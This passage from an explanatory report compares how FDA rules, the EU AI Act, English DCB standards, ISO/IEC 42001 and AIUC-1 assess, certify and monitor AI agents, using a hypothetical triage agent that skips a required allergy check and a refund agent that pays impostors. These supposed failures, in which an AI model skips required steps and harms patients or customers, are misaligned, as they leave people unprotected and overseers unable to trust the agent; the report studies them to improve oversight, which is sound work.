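2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
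3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA, which regulates medical devices, interprets these criteria. FDA previously expected such software to offer several options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA will now usually not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (Chen, 2026) adds that a revised version replaced the 6 January guidance on 29 January.

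Whether an agent counts as a medical device depends on its user and its task. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) lists drug-interaction checks and guideline matching among the functions that can fall outside device rules, while software that detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data remains a device. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists time-critical directives among the features that lead to device oversight. The CITI Program notes that tools for patients are generally devices too. An agent that tells patients which drug to take would therefore probably be a device, but one that suggests a non-urgent prescription to a doctor and gives its reasons might not be.

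Suppose the doctor's agent never opened the allergy record. The FDA would not have reviewed the agent, and the fourth criterion relies on the doctor to judge the agent's reasons. Those reasons might cite the infection and the guideline correctly but not mention allergies, so the doctor would have to notice the omission. DocNotes makes the related point that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real.

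Software that is a medical device usually reaches the market through clearance, in which FDA decides that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The manufacturer submits its risk analysis and test results as evidence. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that on 7 January 2026 FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, one source of advice on that evidence.

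### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates attest

Companies that run refund or booking agents face few product-specific rules of this kind, so their customers often ask for certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for AI agents. Its publisher revises it frequently, so the terms below are from 2025.

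| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The organisation's process for managing AI | A particular AI product and the safeguards around it |
| Who checks | A certification body audits documents and records and interviews staff | An approved auditor reviews the safeguards, and independent testers try to make the agent fail |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with an audit at least once a year | One year, with new tests at least every three months |

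A refund agent that must verify a customer's identity illustrates the difference. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the risk of refunds to impostors, assigned someone to deal with it and followed its own process. If the company was managing the problem as the standard requires, it could pass even if the agent sometimes paid impostors. An AIUC-1 tester could impersonate a customer and ask the agent for a refund.

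AIUC-1 therefore gives more direct evidence of how an agent behaves, but only on the cases tested. Passing shows that the agent follows every rule in a company's refund policy only if the testers had that policy and tested each rule. The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it both a reason to look for expensive faults and a commercial interest in certifying many products.

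A buyer should ask what either certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover only one division of a company, and an AIUC-1 certificate for a customer-service agent does not cover an HR agent from the same supplier.

### The skipped allergy check under each set of rules

Suppose a triage agent recommends amoxicillin without reading the patient's allergy record. The agent has broken R1, even if the patient has no allergy and recovers.

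| Rules | Who should have foreseen it | Evidence before use | Must anyone check the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once in force | Provider | Risk assessment, test results and technical documentation | No, but the system must keep logs and the deployer must monitor its operation |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer and hospital | Hazard logs and safety cases | No |
| FDA, if the agent is a device | Manufacturer | Risk analysis and software tests | No |
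| FDA, if it is not a device | Nobody, under device rules | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified organisation | Records of its risk assessments and controls | No |
| AIUC-1 | The company and its testers | Audited safeguards and test results | Only in test runs, and only if the tests cover R1 |

The table reflects that these rules require adequate controls for possible harm, while R1 requires a specific step. An assessor could reasonably accept a pharmacist's check of every prescription as enough protection and never ask whether the agent read the record. That decision would be harder to defend for an agent that advises patients directly, because nobody would check its advice before the patient acted on it.

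The rules also differ on who confirms that R1 is the right rule. The English standards require a designated clinician to approve the safety documents, while the AI Act leaves the choice of experts largely to the provider. Neither requires a test of whether the person who signs would notice a faulty rule, although people in the experiments on formal rules missed many faulty ones.

### What happens to an approval when the agent changes

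An approval applies to the agent that the assessor examined, and agents change often. Four common changes have different effects on R1:

- **A new model** may skip steps that the old one performed, so earlier test results no longer describe the agent.
- **A new prompt** can change behaviour just as much, as the triage results in *CARE-Bench* showed.
- **A new tool** can bypass the rule. If the constraint covers only `recommend` and the developer adds `renew_prescription`, the agent can renew a drug without reading the allergies and still pass.
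- **A new guideline** can make the rule itself out of date, for example by requiring a pregnancy check. The software has not changed, so no software update prompts a review.

Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the model could easily affect compliance, but a provider can plan for the replacement and describe in advance how it will test the new model.

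The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company could therefore launch a triage agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for years by leaving its design alone. It might even delay adopting a safer model to keep the exemption.

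Many providers do not control the model they use. The European Parliament and Council now require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including model suppliers. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A provider that supplies a hospital should use this agreement to get notice before the model supplier changes or withdraws the model.

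In the United States, a manufacturer needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. It documents smaller changes itself. It can also ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their risks and benefits. Changes that stay within the plan need no new submission.

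For the triage agent, such a plan could require a new model to match the old one on a set of emergency cases and to pass R1 on every test trace. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific and testable, so it might accept an update to the same model more readily than a switch to a different one.

The English standards require the manufacturer to repeat its risk assessment for each modification, and the hospital to consider the effect on its own safety case. If the hospital changes its drug guideline, it has to start that review, because the manufacturer may not know about the change.

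An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally stays valid when a company changes its model, because it covers the company's process, including how it handles changes. Under AIUC-1, the next round of tests would cover the new model, but that round could be up to three months away. A company that changes its model every few weeks should therefore run its own tests before each release.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

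A company's duty to report a skipped allergy check depends mainly on what happened to the patient. Suppose the agent recommends amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, and a pharmacist stops the prescription.

The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health. This near miss would not count, because the patient came to no harm. Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it should have little effect on triage agents before then.

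Device law is broader. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health. In the United States, manufacturers must report, usually within 30 days, a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The intercepted prescription could qualify under both.

No comparable law requires a company to report that its refund agent paid the wrong customer. If the agent reveals personal data, European data protection law may require the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

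Hospitals also report problems voluntarily. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, August 2026) reports that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, has extended its reporting network so that health providers can report AI-related risks. Such a network could reveal patterns that no single hospital would see, such as the same model skipping allergy records at several sites. This reporting is needed now because AI agents are already used in hospital billing and scheduling, and increasingly in decisions about patients (KFF, *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?*, 2026).

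All these reports depend on someone noticing the failure, as the pharmacist noticed the wrong drug. When the agent skips the allergy check for a patient who has no allergy, only the trace shows it, and neither the hospital nor ECRI will learn of it unless somebody looks there. Hospitals that report to ECRI should include the trace and the versions of the model and prompt, or other hospitals will struggle to tell whether they have the same fault.

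### The case for stricter outside certification

An outside assessor has less reason than the manufacturer to overlook a fault. Self-assessment is weakest where buyers cannot easily check the product, as with a triage agent that makes rare but serious mistakes. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would gain business from more testing, but the concern is reasonable. For example, the main evidence for Sentinel came from a study that its developer funded.

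Checking R1 would also take much less work than checking whether an agent's triage decisions are right. Software can read the traces, and any run in which the agent recommends a drug counts as a test, so the assessor doesn't have to wait for emergencies. The assessor would need as many clean runs as in the calculation for missed emergencies, but could repeat the test every time the model changes.

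The medical device industry objects to duplicate assessments. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* cites software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. The software's maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful safety check. This is a good argument against two parallel assessments, but it doesn't rule out examining traces within a single assessment.

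A more serious objection is that if every new prompt needed outside approval, a company that discovered its agent was skipping allergy checks might have to wait weeks to correct it. Assessors are also in short supply. Team-NB warns that notified bodies for medical devices may need a completely new designation under the AI Act, and the amended Act requires those now assessing AI devices to apply by 28 January 2028. The new list of technical categories for these bodies includes "Agentic AI", but adding the category does not increase the number of people who know how to test agents.

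An assessor that tests against a faulty version of R1 will certify an agent that follows the faulty rule, and a hospital that trusts the certificate may then check the agent less carefully. Outside testing would be most useful if the assessor had clinicians review the rules and published which rules it had tested, on how many runs and with which version of the agent.

The case for compulsory testing is strongest for triage software that a company may currently assess without outside review, and for agents that advise patients without a clinician in between. It is weaker for routine refunds, where a company can usually correct a mistake and bears much of the cost itself. Identity checks during refunds are an exception, because a company cannot take back account details once its agent has given them to a stranger.
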